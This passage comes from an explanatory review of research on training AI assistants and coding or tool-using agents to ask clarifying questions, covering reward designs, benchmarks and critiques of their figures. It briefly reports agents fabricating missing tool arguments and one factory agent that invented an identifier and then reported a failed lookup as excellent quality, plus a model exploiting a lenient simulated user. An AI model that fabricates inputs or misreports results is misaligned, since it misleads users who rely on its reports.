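| Outcome and bonus | 74.4 | 76.3 | 16.7 | 53 |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 87.3 | 26.0 | 61 |

The prompted model asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk reversed this, but clear requests are so much more common that most of its questions were still unnecessary. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Some of those 218 questions may be reasonable, because annotators created PACIFIC's ambiguous requests by deleting a detail, and a request they left alone could still be unclear.

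The 16% figure seems to come from PACIFIC's development split rather than its test split. Li and colleagues give it for 1,952 questions they describe as "Val/Test". *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the dataset, reports that 320 of the 1,982 development questions need clarification (16.1%), compared with 270 of the 1,939 test questions (13.9%). *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the test answers are not public. At the test split's rate, the same model would ask unneeded questions 65% of the time.

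Over-asking also depends heavily on the base model. With the same rewards, Gemma 2 9B asked questions on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, so about 17% of its questions were unneeded. Its answers had an F1 score of 77.4, only two points below Qwen's. Most users would probably prefer the Gemma model, but Qwen ranks first on F1 alone because the score doesn't penalize questions.

The ablations (versions with a part removed) support the rewards' separate roles. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous requests. Without the information gain, it still asked often, but the score for its answers after a question fell from 76.8 to 70.0. Freezing the reference model also matters. When the model in training scored its own questions, the final-answer score fell to 60.7, well below the 74.4 without any information gain. Li and colleagues attribute this to the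 reward for the same question changing as the model is updated.

These differences come from single training runs, so the smaller ones may be noise. With a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.3, final answers scored about 70, below the 73.6 with no bonus. There is no obvious reason for a small bonus to do worse than none, so scores probably vary by several points from run to run. The researchers also compared bonus sizes on the same questions they used for the main result, so 79.5 is somewhat inflated.

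To check whether training had damaged ordinary question answering, they tested the model on 500 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ Open, neither of which it had trained on. When it had to answer directly, it scored slightly higher than the original Qwen on both TriviaQA (56.2 against 54.0) and NQ Open (25.9 against 25.1). When it was allowed to ask clarifying questions, it did so on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions.

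Li and colleagues take these low rates as a sign that the model doesn't over-ask. But NQ Open takes its questions from Natural Questions, as does AmbigQA, whose annotators found almost half of the training questions ambiguous. An ask rate of 9.4% could therefore mean that the model misses most of the ambiguity outside financial tables. Not all of its questions were useful, either. In one published example, the model asks whether the user means the American gangster who was due to leave Alcatraz in November 1939, which mostly repeats what the user seems to have asked.

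### Why the supervised start never asked

Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on example dialogues, and the resulting model never asked a question. They conclude that this supervised stage does not teach a model when to ask. Other supervised training can, since Chen and colleagues' supervised model learned when to ask from just 250 PACIFIC conversations.

The training data may explain the difference. The appendix to the CIGAsk paper describes 84 training steps on about 1,300 multi-turn dialogues but doesn't give the share of targets that are questions. In PACIFIC's training split, 12.4% of turns need clarification. If CIGAsk's targets had a similar mix and the model couldn't tell which requests needed clarification, it would learn to ask about 12% of the time, by the earlier argument about the SFT loss.

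A model like that asks about one time in eight at a temperature of 1, but never asks under greedy decoding, when it always takes the most likely action. The researchers used greedy decoding for at least some evaluations and a temperature of 1 for the training conversations, so the model could have had a real tendency to ask despite the reported rate of zero. It must have had some tendency to ask, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the questions that a model produces.

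This explanation is uncertain because the paper calls the dialogues "clarification trajectories", which suggests that many of them contain questions. If so, it is puzzling that the model never asked any.

### Setting the price of a question

CIGAsk's bonus fixes the penalty for a needless question during training. Berant and colleagues instead put the price in the model's prompt, so that a developer can change it later without retraining. Their reward is

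R = F1 − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model can answer one reading, answer several readings at once, or ask a question first. If a question would raise the expected F1 by 10 points, it is worth asking at a price of α = 2 but not at α = 20. An answer that covers a second reading in 10 extra words costs 7 points at β = 0.7. This is the earlier rule for when to ask, with Q stated in the prompt.

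Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B by sampling many conversations for each request and combination of penalties, then fine-tuning on the best. To choose these, they averaged the reward over the request's possible readings, found the sequence of actions with the highest average, and kept only conversations that followed it. Keeping the conversation with the highest reward instead would have favoured lucky guesses. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's or the women's team, and a direct answer about the men's team is scored as correct whenever the simulated user happened to mean that team.

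On AmbigQA, the trained model responded to the price as intended, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which only had the prices explained in its prompt, did the opposite:

| Model | Ask rate at α = 0 (%) | At α = 2 (%) | At α = 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9 | 29.8 | 22.4 |

The trained model also generalized to prices not used in training, with ask rates between those for the neighbouring prices. Gemini 3 Flash already adjusted its ask rate in the right direction without this training, so newer models may need less of it.

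The penalty for asking a question controls how many questions the model asks better than it controls which requests it asks about. On PACIFIC, raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed the best decision about whether to ask for some requests, and the model changed its decision correctly for 62% of them. Of all the changes the model made, 58% were correct. On AmbigQA, both figures were below 50%.

Needless questions can make answers worse. An untrained Gemma scored 31.9 on clear AmbigQA questions when it always asked and 35.6 when it always answered, and asking also lowered its score on PACIFIC. Zhang and colleagues had found that asking improved answers to clear questions, but their simulated user knew the correct answer, while this one knows only the intended reading. The different results fit the suspicion that the earlier gain came partly from hints, although the models and training also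 differ.

Someone still has to choose the price. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from users' preferences or feedback, which they leave to future work.

### A test with human users

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask about images and then tested it on people. They began with long descriptions of photographs and had a language model split each into at least 20 details. They hid between 1 and 15 of these, and a model rewrote the rest as a short request. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but leaves out the horse and buggy painted on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

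The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks a simulated user about the picture and then writes a full description for an image generator. For k hidden details, the reward is

reward = (hidden details that appear in the final description) / k

During training, the assistant asked exactly one question per hidden detail. With a simulated user who answered every question, it recovered 78.2% of the hidden details on new pictures, compared with 27.7% for the untrained model. When it could not ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6%, about the same as before training, so the improvement came from the conversation, not from better guessing.

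When the assistant could decide for itself when to stop asking questions, it asked fewer and recovered fewer details. This isn't surprising, since every training request had something missing and the number of questions was fixed. The method teaches the assistant what to ask, but it can't teach it to answer a complete request without asking questions.

In a preregistered experiment, 76 people each tried to recreate six photographs, three with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one. They wrote their own requests, could see the target photo throughout, and could stop after any question, up to a limit of 15. The averages per picture were:

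| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time (seconds) | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Increase in similarity between generated image and photo | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row uses the cosine similarity of numerical representations to compare the image from the participant's request alone with the image after the questions. After adjustment for the picture and the number of questions, the trained assistant's advantage was 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.024).

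This is the best evidence among these studies that training on a simulated user can help real people. The trained assistant got better results with fewer questions and in less time, though participants had to read and write more. How much better the pictures were is harder to judge, because the researchers didn't ask participants whether they were more satisfied, and a difference of 0.014 in cosine similarity has no obvious meaning for a user. They also compared the assistant only with its untrained version, so a stronger model with a good prompt might do as well.

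### Simulated users answer too readily

Pranav and colleagues also built an "impatient" simulated user, but people were much less patient. On average, the simulated user answers about two thirds of the questions the assistant is allowed to ask, which would be about ten with a limit of 15. The human participants answered a median of three. The simulated user's patience is drawn at random before the conversation starts, so it doesn't depend on the questions. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough, which would explain why they answered fewer questions from the better assistant.

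Training with the impatient user brought no clear benefit. When the researchers tested both assistants on impatient simulated users, the one trained with patient users recovered slightly more (69.1% versus 65.9%).

A model may also learn to exploit a simulated user that reveals too much. Before training, the image assistant asked narrow questions such as "What color are the lanterns?" After training, it tended to ask broad ones about what the background or the scene should include. The simulated user was supposed to give one detail at a time and deflect open-ended questions, but in an audit, 31% of its answers to the trained assistant contained two or more hidden details.

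Pranav and colleagues conclude that the assistant doesn't simply exploit the simulator, because the simulated user volunteered only 1% of the details without a related question. But they counted a detail as requested even if the question merely named its topic, and 81% of the details were requested only in this way. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was also both the auditor and the simulated user. People wrote longer answers to broad questions too, so the habit of asking them isn't purely an artefact of the simulation, though it does shift more of the work to the user.

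Simulated users can also break their instructions in ways that help or mislead the model. One that knows a lot may ignore the assistant and answer the original question itself, so Berant and colleagues discard a conversation if more than half of the words in the user's final answer don't appear in the assistant's response. A weak simulated user may give the wrong reply to a good question. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5 3B as the simulated user, the trained model asked questions on 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%. In eight conversations they checked by hand, the 3B model's reply matched the intended request only once. A 7B model's reply matched all eight times, and training with it gave results close to GPT-4o's.

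STaR-GATE's win rate also depended on which model simulated the user. It fell from 72% to 65% with Mistral 7B and to at most 62% with Gemma 7B. Andukuri and colleagues suggest training with several different simulated users so that the model doesn't adapt to just one.

Even a simulated user that follows its instructions perfectly has an advantage over most people, because its goal is fully specified from the start. In PACIFIC, the missing fact is usually a single deleted item, such as a year, which the user can supply in a few words. The participants in the image experiment also had the finished picture in front of them. By contrast, someone who asks for a café poster may not know what should be in the background until they see a first draft.

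## Teaching code models to ask about missing requirements

Programmers can often state what they want more exactly than someone who asks for a poster, because they can write tests that run a program on an input and compare the output with the correct one. Researchers who train a code model to ask questions can therefore check whether the questions led to a working program without a judge model.

*Python Code Generation by Asking Clarification Questions* (2023) introduced CodeClarQA, a dataset that adds synthetic clarifying questions and answers to pairs of descriptions and programs. Models wrote more accurate code when they had the answers. Deciding when to ask and what to ask about remained open problems. Wu and colleagues tried to teach both with ClarifyCoder by altering clear problems and fine-tuning a code model on the result.

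### Unclear problems as sets of programs

In the sets defined earlier, H contains the programs that meet every stated requirement and H* those that the user would accept. Suppose the user wants a function that adds 4 to every element of a list, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 5, 6, 7:

| Kind of problem | Stated requirements | Programs in H |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Add 4 to every element of the list. | The same programs as in H* |
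| Ambiguous | Increment the list by 4. | Programs that add 4 to every element, and programs that put 4 at the end |
| Incomplete | Add the usual amount to every element of the list. | Programs that add 1, programs that add 2, and so on |
| Inconsistent | Add 4 to every element of the list. For example, 1, 2, 3 becomes 4, 5, 6. | None |

H is larger than H* for both ambiguous and incomplete problems, so its size alone doesn't separate the two kinds.

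Taken literally, this definition makes almost every real problem unclear. Few descriptions of a list function specify what should happen if the list contains text, and a user who cares about that has a smaller H* than the description implies. The definition also leaves out how likely a model is to write an unacceptable program. ClarifyGPT's check accounts for that likelihood by running programs the model wrote.

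Experiments have to use a set of tests in place of H*. If no test includes an empty list, a program's behaviour on empty lists doesn't affect its score, however much the user cares about it.

### How ClarifyCoder makes its training data

The method has five steps:

1. Take clear problems from APPS, a public collection of 10,000 programming problems.
2. Have Google's Gemini model rewrite them to be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent.
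3. Pair each altered problem with clarifying questions as the target response.
4. Mix these examples with clear problems that have code as the target.
5. Fine-tune a code model on the mixture, using a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) that offers both acts, asking questions and writing code.

The second and third steps produced 29,896 examples in the three classes, nearly three per APPS problem. That is almost fifty times the 611 clarifying questions people wrote by hand for Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

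The mixing ratio in the fourth step matters because a model that cannot tell altered problems from clear ones learns to ask questions as often as they appear among its training targets. With three altered problems for each clear one, it would ask 75% of the time. A high ask rate on altered problems could therefore come from the mixture alone, so the ask rate on clear problems is needed to determine whether the model can tell the two apart.

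Wu and colleagues also compared computing the loss on every token in an example, including the problem, with computing it only on the target response. If a problem has 400 tokens and the clarifying questions have 50, the questions supply only 11% of the terms in the full loss. Most of the training then goes into reproducing problem descriptions, which the model never has to write. Computing the loss on the response alone removes those terms, so training should change the model's behaviour more.

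To check the data, the researchers compared the perplexity of the altered problems with that of the clarifying questions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is high for text that a model predicts poorly. Problems and questions are different kinds of text, so their perplexities could differ even if Gemini had left every problem unchanged. The researchers would have to compare each altered problem with its original to learn what the rewriting did, and even that would only measure how predictable the wording is. The information gain that Kim and colleagues used has the same weakness. A more direct check would give a model both versions and see whether it solves fewer of the altered ones, much as Pu and colleagues did with agents in LHAW.

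### More questions, fewer solved problems

Wu and colleagues tested ClarifyCoder on HumanEvalComm, an earlier benchmark by Wu and Fard. It contains short Python problems from HumanEval, with descriptions altered to be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. It measures how often a model asks questions and how often those questions are good, as judged by a language model. In the original HumanEvalComm study, more than 60% of the models' responses to altered problems were code rather than questions.

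Fine-tuning changed that behaviour substantially, but the model ended up solving fewer problems:

| Version of the model | Asks about altered problems (%) | Pass rate after clarification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 24 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned, loss on the whole text | 57 | 35 |
| Fine-tuned, loss on the response only | 64 | 29 |

A user of the last version would answer many more questions and get a working program less often. The pass rate can fall if the original model's guesses were often right. HumanEval is old and widely copied, so a model may be able to fill in a deleted requirement from memory.

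More asking doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. If the pass rates cover all altered problems, including those the model didn't ask about, and fine-tuning changed only how often it asked, then the first two rows imply that the model solves about 26% of the problems it asks about and 47% of the others. At an ask rate of 64%, it should solve 33.5%, but it solved 29%. Fine-tuning probably also made the model worse at writing code after a conversation, since the recipe trains its first response but not the program it writes after the user replies. Andukuri and colleagues had a more extreme version of this problem with STaR-GATE, which kept asking questions when they left final responses out of the training data.

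The ask rates also depend on how the researchers worded the test. They wrote a second version of HumanEvalComm's problems that was meant to draw questions. This is reasonable if some of the original alterations left nothing to ask about, but it makes the benchmark less useful for predicting how often the model would ask about the unclear requests programmers write in practice.

The model's score on the original HumanEval problems held after fine-tuning, so it can still write code for a clear description. Whether the score also rules out over-asking depends on the prompt. If the prompt lets the model either ask a question or write code, a needless question produces no program and counts as a failure. A model that solves 70% of clear problems would drop to 63% if it started asking about a random tenth of them, so a steady score would be good evidence that it rarely asks needless questions.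 If the prompt simply requests code, the model is unlikely to ask, and it could keep its score but still over-ask often under the other prompt.

Wu and colleagues later retitled their paper *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* By these figures, a code model can learn to ask clarifying questions, but asking them did not help it solve the problems.

### What newer code agents ask about

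ClarEval tests the content of an agent's questions more closely. Li and colleagues took 750 clear problems, 150 from HumanEval and 600 from the harder and more recent LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o made three versions of each by removing the goal, removing technical premises, or replacing a precise term with a vague one, for a total of 2,250 tasks. Experts listed the information needed to resolve the ambiguity in each task.

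The benchmark scores an agent's first response by the share of the user's key intents its questions cover and the share of missing premises they identify. In a longer conversation, a scripted user replies, sometimes giving only part of the answer or introducing a new ambiguity. Li and colleagues then measure recall (the share of missing premises the agent has cleared up by the end) and the average turn on which it cleared them up. If a problem lacks four premises and the agent clears up two on the first turn and one on the third, its recall is 3/4 and its average turn is (1 + 1 + 3)/3 ≈ 1.67.

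The average leaves out premises that the agent never clarifies, so an agent that clarifies one premise on the first turn and then stops gets the best possible value, 1. A combined score that adjusts recall for the number of turns is meant to correct this. None of the basic scores penalizes extra questions within a turn, so an agent could raise its coverage by asking about everything it can think of.

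Li and colleagues tested eleven models and agents from 2025 or earlier. In the first response, GPT5-Coder covered 86.7% of the key intents, Qwen2.5-Coder 85.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 85.2%. They report that GPT5-Coder led by 8 to 9 percentage points, but its lead was less than 2. Their error is larger for missing premises. GPT5-Coder identified 66.1% of these and the next two models about 63%, a gap of about 3 points that they report as approximately 20.

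Conversation helped a good deal. By the end of the conversation, GPT5-Coder had recovered 95.1% of the missing premises and Claude Opus 4.1 had recovered 93.0%. The models differed more in the number of turns they took, which averaged 1.5 for GPT5-Coder and 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

Oddly, coverage of key intents moved in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score over a whole conversation, 75.4%, so GPT5-Coder must have fallen from 86.7% to 75.4% or lower. Coverage of the same intents couldn't fall with more turns, because the questions an agent has already asked would still count. The scores in the two settings must therefore be based on different intents, perhaps because the scripted users introduce new ambiguities, so they aren't comparable. Li and colleagues also find only a weak correlation between performance in the two settings (r = 0.32). With eleven models, the 95%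 interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.77, so the true correlation could be strong or absent.

It is also unclear how many of the 2,250 tasks these scores cover. The researchers write that all tasks in their experiments come from HumanEval. The pass rates given earlier for GPT-4o are consistent with this, since they match whole numbers of problems out of HumanEval's 164. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about coding agents, reports that ClarEval's baseline rises from 8.94% to 89.02% once the agent has the clarification. If the second figure is right, the deleted information was nearly always enough to restore the task.

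To check whether the altered tasks sound natural, two experts rated 50 of them alongside real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, without knowing which were which. The altered tasks averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the real questions 4.25. Li and colleagues conclude that the two are statistically indistinguishable, but if there were also 50 real questions, the altered tasks could still score up to about 0.4 points lower on average. A model may also pick up on patterns across thousands of rewrites that a person rating 50 would miss.

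All of ClarEval's altered tasks need clarification, so an agent that asks about every programming problem is not penalized. The 750 original problems would have been an obvious set of clear requests for testing whether agents ask too often.

### Which missing information affects real software work

A HumanEval problem can be solved in a few lines of code, but in ordinary software development, a user reports an issue with a large program and may leave out many details at once. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Underspecificity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated three abilities an agent needs in this setting: noticing that information is missing, asking for it, and using the reply. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) focus on asking in *Asking What Matters*. They measured which information matters and which questions users can answer, then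 built a reward from the results.

They began with 112 issues from SWE-Bench that experts had rated as seriously underspecified. From the experts' explanations, they derived six categories of missing information:

| Category | Example of what an issue might lack | Issues that lack it (%) | Weight in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or the trace showing where the program crashed | 65 or 33 | 0.340 |
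| Implementation details | Which functions to change and how | 37 | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The Python version or operating system | 3 | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 12 | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 33 or 65 | 0.105 |
| External references | Documentation behind a broken link | 15 | 0.065 |

Two rows have alternative figures because the paper's table and text disagree. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of the issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but in the text these figures are swapped.

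The weights come from an experiment with the rewritten issues described earlier, where GPT-5 had removed one to three categories at a time. A coding agent based on the open model Seed OSS 36B attempted 700 of these issues without being able to ask questions. It fixed 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided this loss among the categories using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a piece of information over every order in which the pieces could be added. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the implementation details, 35% with only the error message, 28% with only the details and 40% with both. The error message adds 15 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 13.5. The details add 8 points if they come first and 5 if they come second, so their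 value is 6.5. The two values sum to the total gain of 20 points. The researchers applied the same method to a statistical model that predicts success from the categories present in an issue, and took the average size of each category's effect.

Error information had the largest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). The weights in the table are these values divided by their sum. The ranking makes sense, because an error message often names the file where the agent should look, but it is uncertain. The confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat the order as a trend, not an established ranking. Also, GPT-5 could remove a category only from issues that contained it, so some of the values may reflect differences between kinds of issue.

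The researchers argue that the information users most often leave out is not the information that matters most. Whether this is true depends on which of the contradictory figures is correct. If expected behaviour is missing from 65% of issues, the claim holds, because its weight is only 0.105. If the table is right, error information is both the most common gap and the most important one, so a model that asked about the most common gaps first would also start with the most important information. The main exception would then be version details, which are rarely missing but heavily weighted.

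### Which questions a user can answer

A question about something important is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about 500 altered issues, then had GPT-5 sort the questions into three groups. A question is answerable if only the full issue contains the answer, redundant if the altered issue also contains it, and unanswerable if neither does.

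They then searched for features that distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and found 60. These fall into four themes:

| Theme | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | Share the stack trace | What is the middleware execution order? |
| Ask for a precise value | Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? |
| Ask for something small | Provide a 10-line script that shows the problem | Describe your entire architecture |
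| Ask for something the user can do or see | Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? |

The advice is sensible, though the measured differences are small, with median effect sizes between 0.07 and 0.11. The definition of "answerable" is also narrow. A real user can run the tests and paste the output in a minute, but a request for that output counts as answerable only if the original issue already included it. On the other hand, the full issue may contain details that a particular user wouldn't have known.

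Asking more questions didn't reliably help the agent. Its success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share that could be answered fell. The researchers suspect that unusable questions and replies clutter the agent's context and cancel out the benefit of the useful ones.

### A reward that never runs the program

CLARITI, a trained version of Qwen3 8B, reads an issue and writes a set of questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Its training issues come from SWE-Gym, which covers different software projects from those in the test. DeepSeek-V3 removed information from these issues, identified what was missing and turned each gap into a question. The researchers then discarded questions that mentioned anything found only in the full issue. This filter catches some leaks that a ban on referring to the original issue would miss.

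They fine-tuned Qwen on 3,000 of these examples. The model then tended to ask for information already in the issue, or to ask stock questions that would fit any issue. To correct this, they trained it further on another 1,000 issues with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used for CIGAsk.

The obvious reward would be whether the coding agent fixes the issue after getting the replies. Each reward would then require a complete agent run of up to 30 steps, which the researchers considered too expensive, and a failed run wouldn't reveal which question was at fault. Instead, a judge model (Qwen3 32B) scores each set of questions on four properties:

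- non-redundancy = 1 − (questions that the altered issue already answers) / (all questions)
- diversity = 1 − (stock or repeated questions) / (all questions)
- answerability = (questions that the full issue answers) / (all questions)
- relevance = average weight of the questions' categories

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity gets no reward. The order of the checks matters because redundant questions are easy to answer. Without the non-redundancy check, a model could read that a build failed with exit code 1, ask for the exit code, and get credit for an answerable question about an error.

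Suppose the model asks four questions, about the error, the steps to reproduce it, the software version and the expected behaviour. One is redundant, one is a stock question and two are answerable, so the first three scores are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Relevance is (0.340 + 0.143 + 0.163 + 0.105)/4 = 0.19, and the reward, the mean of the four scores, is 0.55. A single good question about the error would give a reward of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.34)/4 = 0.84.

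Because every score is an average over questions, adding a question raises the reward only if it scores above the current average. A second question that fills a different gap equally well adds nothing. This discourages long lists of questions, but it could also leave important gaps unfilled. However, the average number of questions doubled during reinforcement learning, from 1.5 to 3.0, so the model did not settle on asking one safe question.

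With the printed weights, relevance has little effect on the reward. For a single question, switching from the least to the most important category adds 0.07, while switching from unanswerable to answerable adds 0.25. But the relevance scores that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report are around 0.6, well above the largest weight. They must have rescaled the scores, so relevance may have counted for more during training.

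### How much CLARITI's questions helped

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 altered issues, with the same coding agent as before. GPT-5 played the user and took its replies from the full issue. The last column is calculated by multiplying the number of questions by the share that were answerable:

| Source of the questions | Issues fixed (%) | Questions per issue | Answerable (%) | Answerable questions per issue |
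|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 33.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2 | 1.5 | 38.2 | 0.6 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4 | 2.5 | 34.1 | 0.9 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0 | 2.2 | 39.0 | 0.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 | 1.1 |
| None needed (full issue) | 41.6 | – | – | – |

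The agent fixed 92 issues with CLARITI's questions and 56 when it couldn't ask, a much larger difference than chance would produce. It fixed 89 with GPT-5's questions, so the two are effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues point out that CLARITI reached 88% of the agent's success rate with the full issues, but that figure includes issues the agent could fix without any help. Removing information lowered the success rate by 19.2 percentage points, and CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%.

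CLARITI's outcome is better than ClarifyCoder's, where the model asked more questions after training but solved fewer problems. The two methods differ in many ways, but it probably helped that CLARITI only writes questions, so training it couldn't damage the separate agent that writes the code.

Supervised fine-tuning on synthesized questions raised the share of fixed issues only from 22.4% to 24.2%, and reinforcement learning added another 12.6 points. The researchers' explanation is that the fine-tuned model had learned to ask questions but not what to ask. The question counts only partly fit this explanation, since the model also asked half as many questions before reinforcement learning as after it.

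The explanation for why answerability matters is weaker. Without that part of the reward, the agent fixed only 24.4% of issues, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent by cluttering its context. But 24.4% is slightly higher than the result with no questions. The agent also did better with GPT-5 nano's questions, which were just as often unanswerable and twice as numerous. Removing the relevance reward instead of the answerability reward left about the same number of answerable questions per issue, yet the agent fixed 19 more issues. Much of the difference must come from something about the questions that neither score measures.

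Removing the relevance reward led to 12 fewer resolved issues out of 250, a drop that could partly be chance. The reward did change what the model asked about. CLARITI asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5 and 6.0% for GPT-5 nano. In one issue, a documentation tool put unwanted spaces into a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, a short example reproducing the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces were explicit in an intermediate file or came from the typesetting system's flexible spacing, which few users would know.

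Even for CLARITI, only 37% of questions were answerable by the researchers' definition, so a user who got three questions could typically answer about one from the original issue. The model was also poor at identifying gaps that only someone who understood the code would notice. Its input includes the text of the issue but not the code, so it may ask for something that the coding agent could find in the files.

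In one case, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano asked only redundant ones. The researchers call this strategic abstention but suspect that it is a by-product of the reward. Every issue in CLARITI's training and in the main test had something missing, so this case doesn't show that the model can recognize a complete issue.

In *Ask or Assume*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) improved results without fine-tuning by using separate agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to decide whether information was missing and to write the code. This system fixed 69.4% of underspecified SWE-Bench issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. These rates aren't comparable with CLARITI's, whose coding agent fixed only 41.6% of issues even with the full description. Edwards and Schuster also report that their system asked less on simple tasks and more on complex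 ones, which CLARITI's reward doesn't directly train a model to do.

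## Teaching tool-using agents to ask for missing arguments

No fixed list sets out what a bug report must contain, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to estimate from agent runs which details matter. A software tool comes with such a list. Its specification gives the tool's name, a description of what it does, and its parameters, which are the inputs it accepts. To call the tool, an agent writes the name and an argument (a concrete value) for each parameter. The tool won't run without its required parameters, while the optional ones can stay empty. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, use a loan calculator as an example. Its specification might look like this:

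| Parameter | Required? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| vehicle_cost | Yes | Price of the car |
| initial_deposit | Yes | Down payment |
| duration_months | Yes | Length of the loan |
| annual_rate_percent | Yes | Yearly interest rate |
| final_payment | No | Lump sum due at the end (0 if left empty) |

In the published example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% annual interest. The calculation also requires the down payment and the loan term, so the assistant asks for them, and the user replies $8,000 and 60 months. The payment is then $512 a month. An agent that filled in a down payment of zero and a term of 60 months without asking would get $664. Its call would be valid and its arithmetic correct, so the user would have no sign that the agent had made up part of the input.

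An agent that invents a missing argument can also report a failed search as good news. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a simulated factory, built on the open model Qwen3-32B. When a user asked for defect trends at the bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier for the station, and the database returned no rows. The agent then reported that the station's quality was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

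*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an earlier benchmark on which models tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking for them. The review links this to next-token prediction, the objective behind most language-model training, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same objective teaches a model to ask if its training targets contain questions. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) instead points to public tool-use datasets, which contain many examples of models calling an available tool and far fewer of models not calling one.

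### Why missing arguments are easy to label, and where the labels go wrong

Tool-use datasets already pair each request with the correct call, so researchers can delete a required parameter's value from the request and know at once what is missing, what the agent should ask and what the user should reply. Pu and colleagues, by contrast, needed several agent runs per deletion to find out whether the deletion mattered. Researchers can also grade the agent by comparing its final call with the original.

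But the user doesn't always have to supply a parameter that the tool requires. A down payment of zero is a reasonable default for a first estimate, as long as the agent states the assumption. The user may also have mentioned the $8,000 earlier in the conversation. Conversely, the agent can need to ask about an optional parameter. A lump sum at the end of the loan would change the monthly payment a great deal, but a model trained to check only the required parameters would never ask about it.

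Another tool may supply the missing value. In the bonding station case, the user had named the station clearly and the agent had access to the right data, so it should have looked up the identifier rather than asked. Crouse and colleagues create requests that need such lookups. In one, the user asks for a ticket to a film without giving a time. The booking tool requires a time, so the agent first calls a tool that lists the showings. A labelling rule that compares the request with the booking tool's parameters would wrongly mark the request as needing a question before the lookup.

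In the published example, however, the agent then books the first showing on the list. The lookup returns the showtimes but not which one the user can attend, so the training target still contains a guess. A better agent would look up the showings and then ask the user to choose.

### How When2Call makes its requests

When2Call is both a test and a training set. Its test requests start from human-written ones in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark for tool calls, and its training requests start from a synthetic collection called APIGen. An open model, Mixtral 8x22B, does all the rewriting:

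1. Keep only requests that need a tool, for example because they depend on live information or a private database.
2. Pick one required parameter of the right tool, provided the tool has at least two.
3. Rewrite the request without that parameter's value and leave everything else as it was.
4. Write a question that asks for the missing value.

The minimum of two required parameters prevents "empty" requests such as "What is the current stock price?", where the only required value has been removed. People do type requests like that, so the rule excludes some realistic cases. The rewriting prompt also forbids phrases such as "a specific date", which would reveal that a date was removed. In the fourth step, Mixtral receives the rewritten request and the name of the missing parameter but not the deleted value, so it can't leak that value into the question.

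Ross and colleagues also keep each original request unchanged and have Mixtral write a related request that the tool can't fulfil. Every request comes with four possible responses. For the car loan with only its length missing, they might be:

| Response type | Example | When it is correct |
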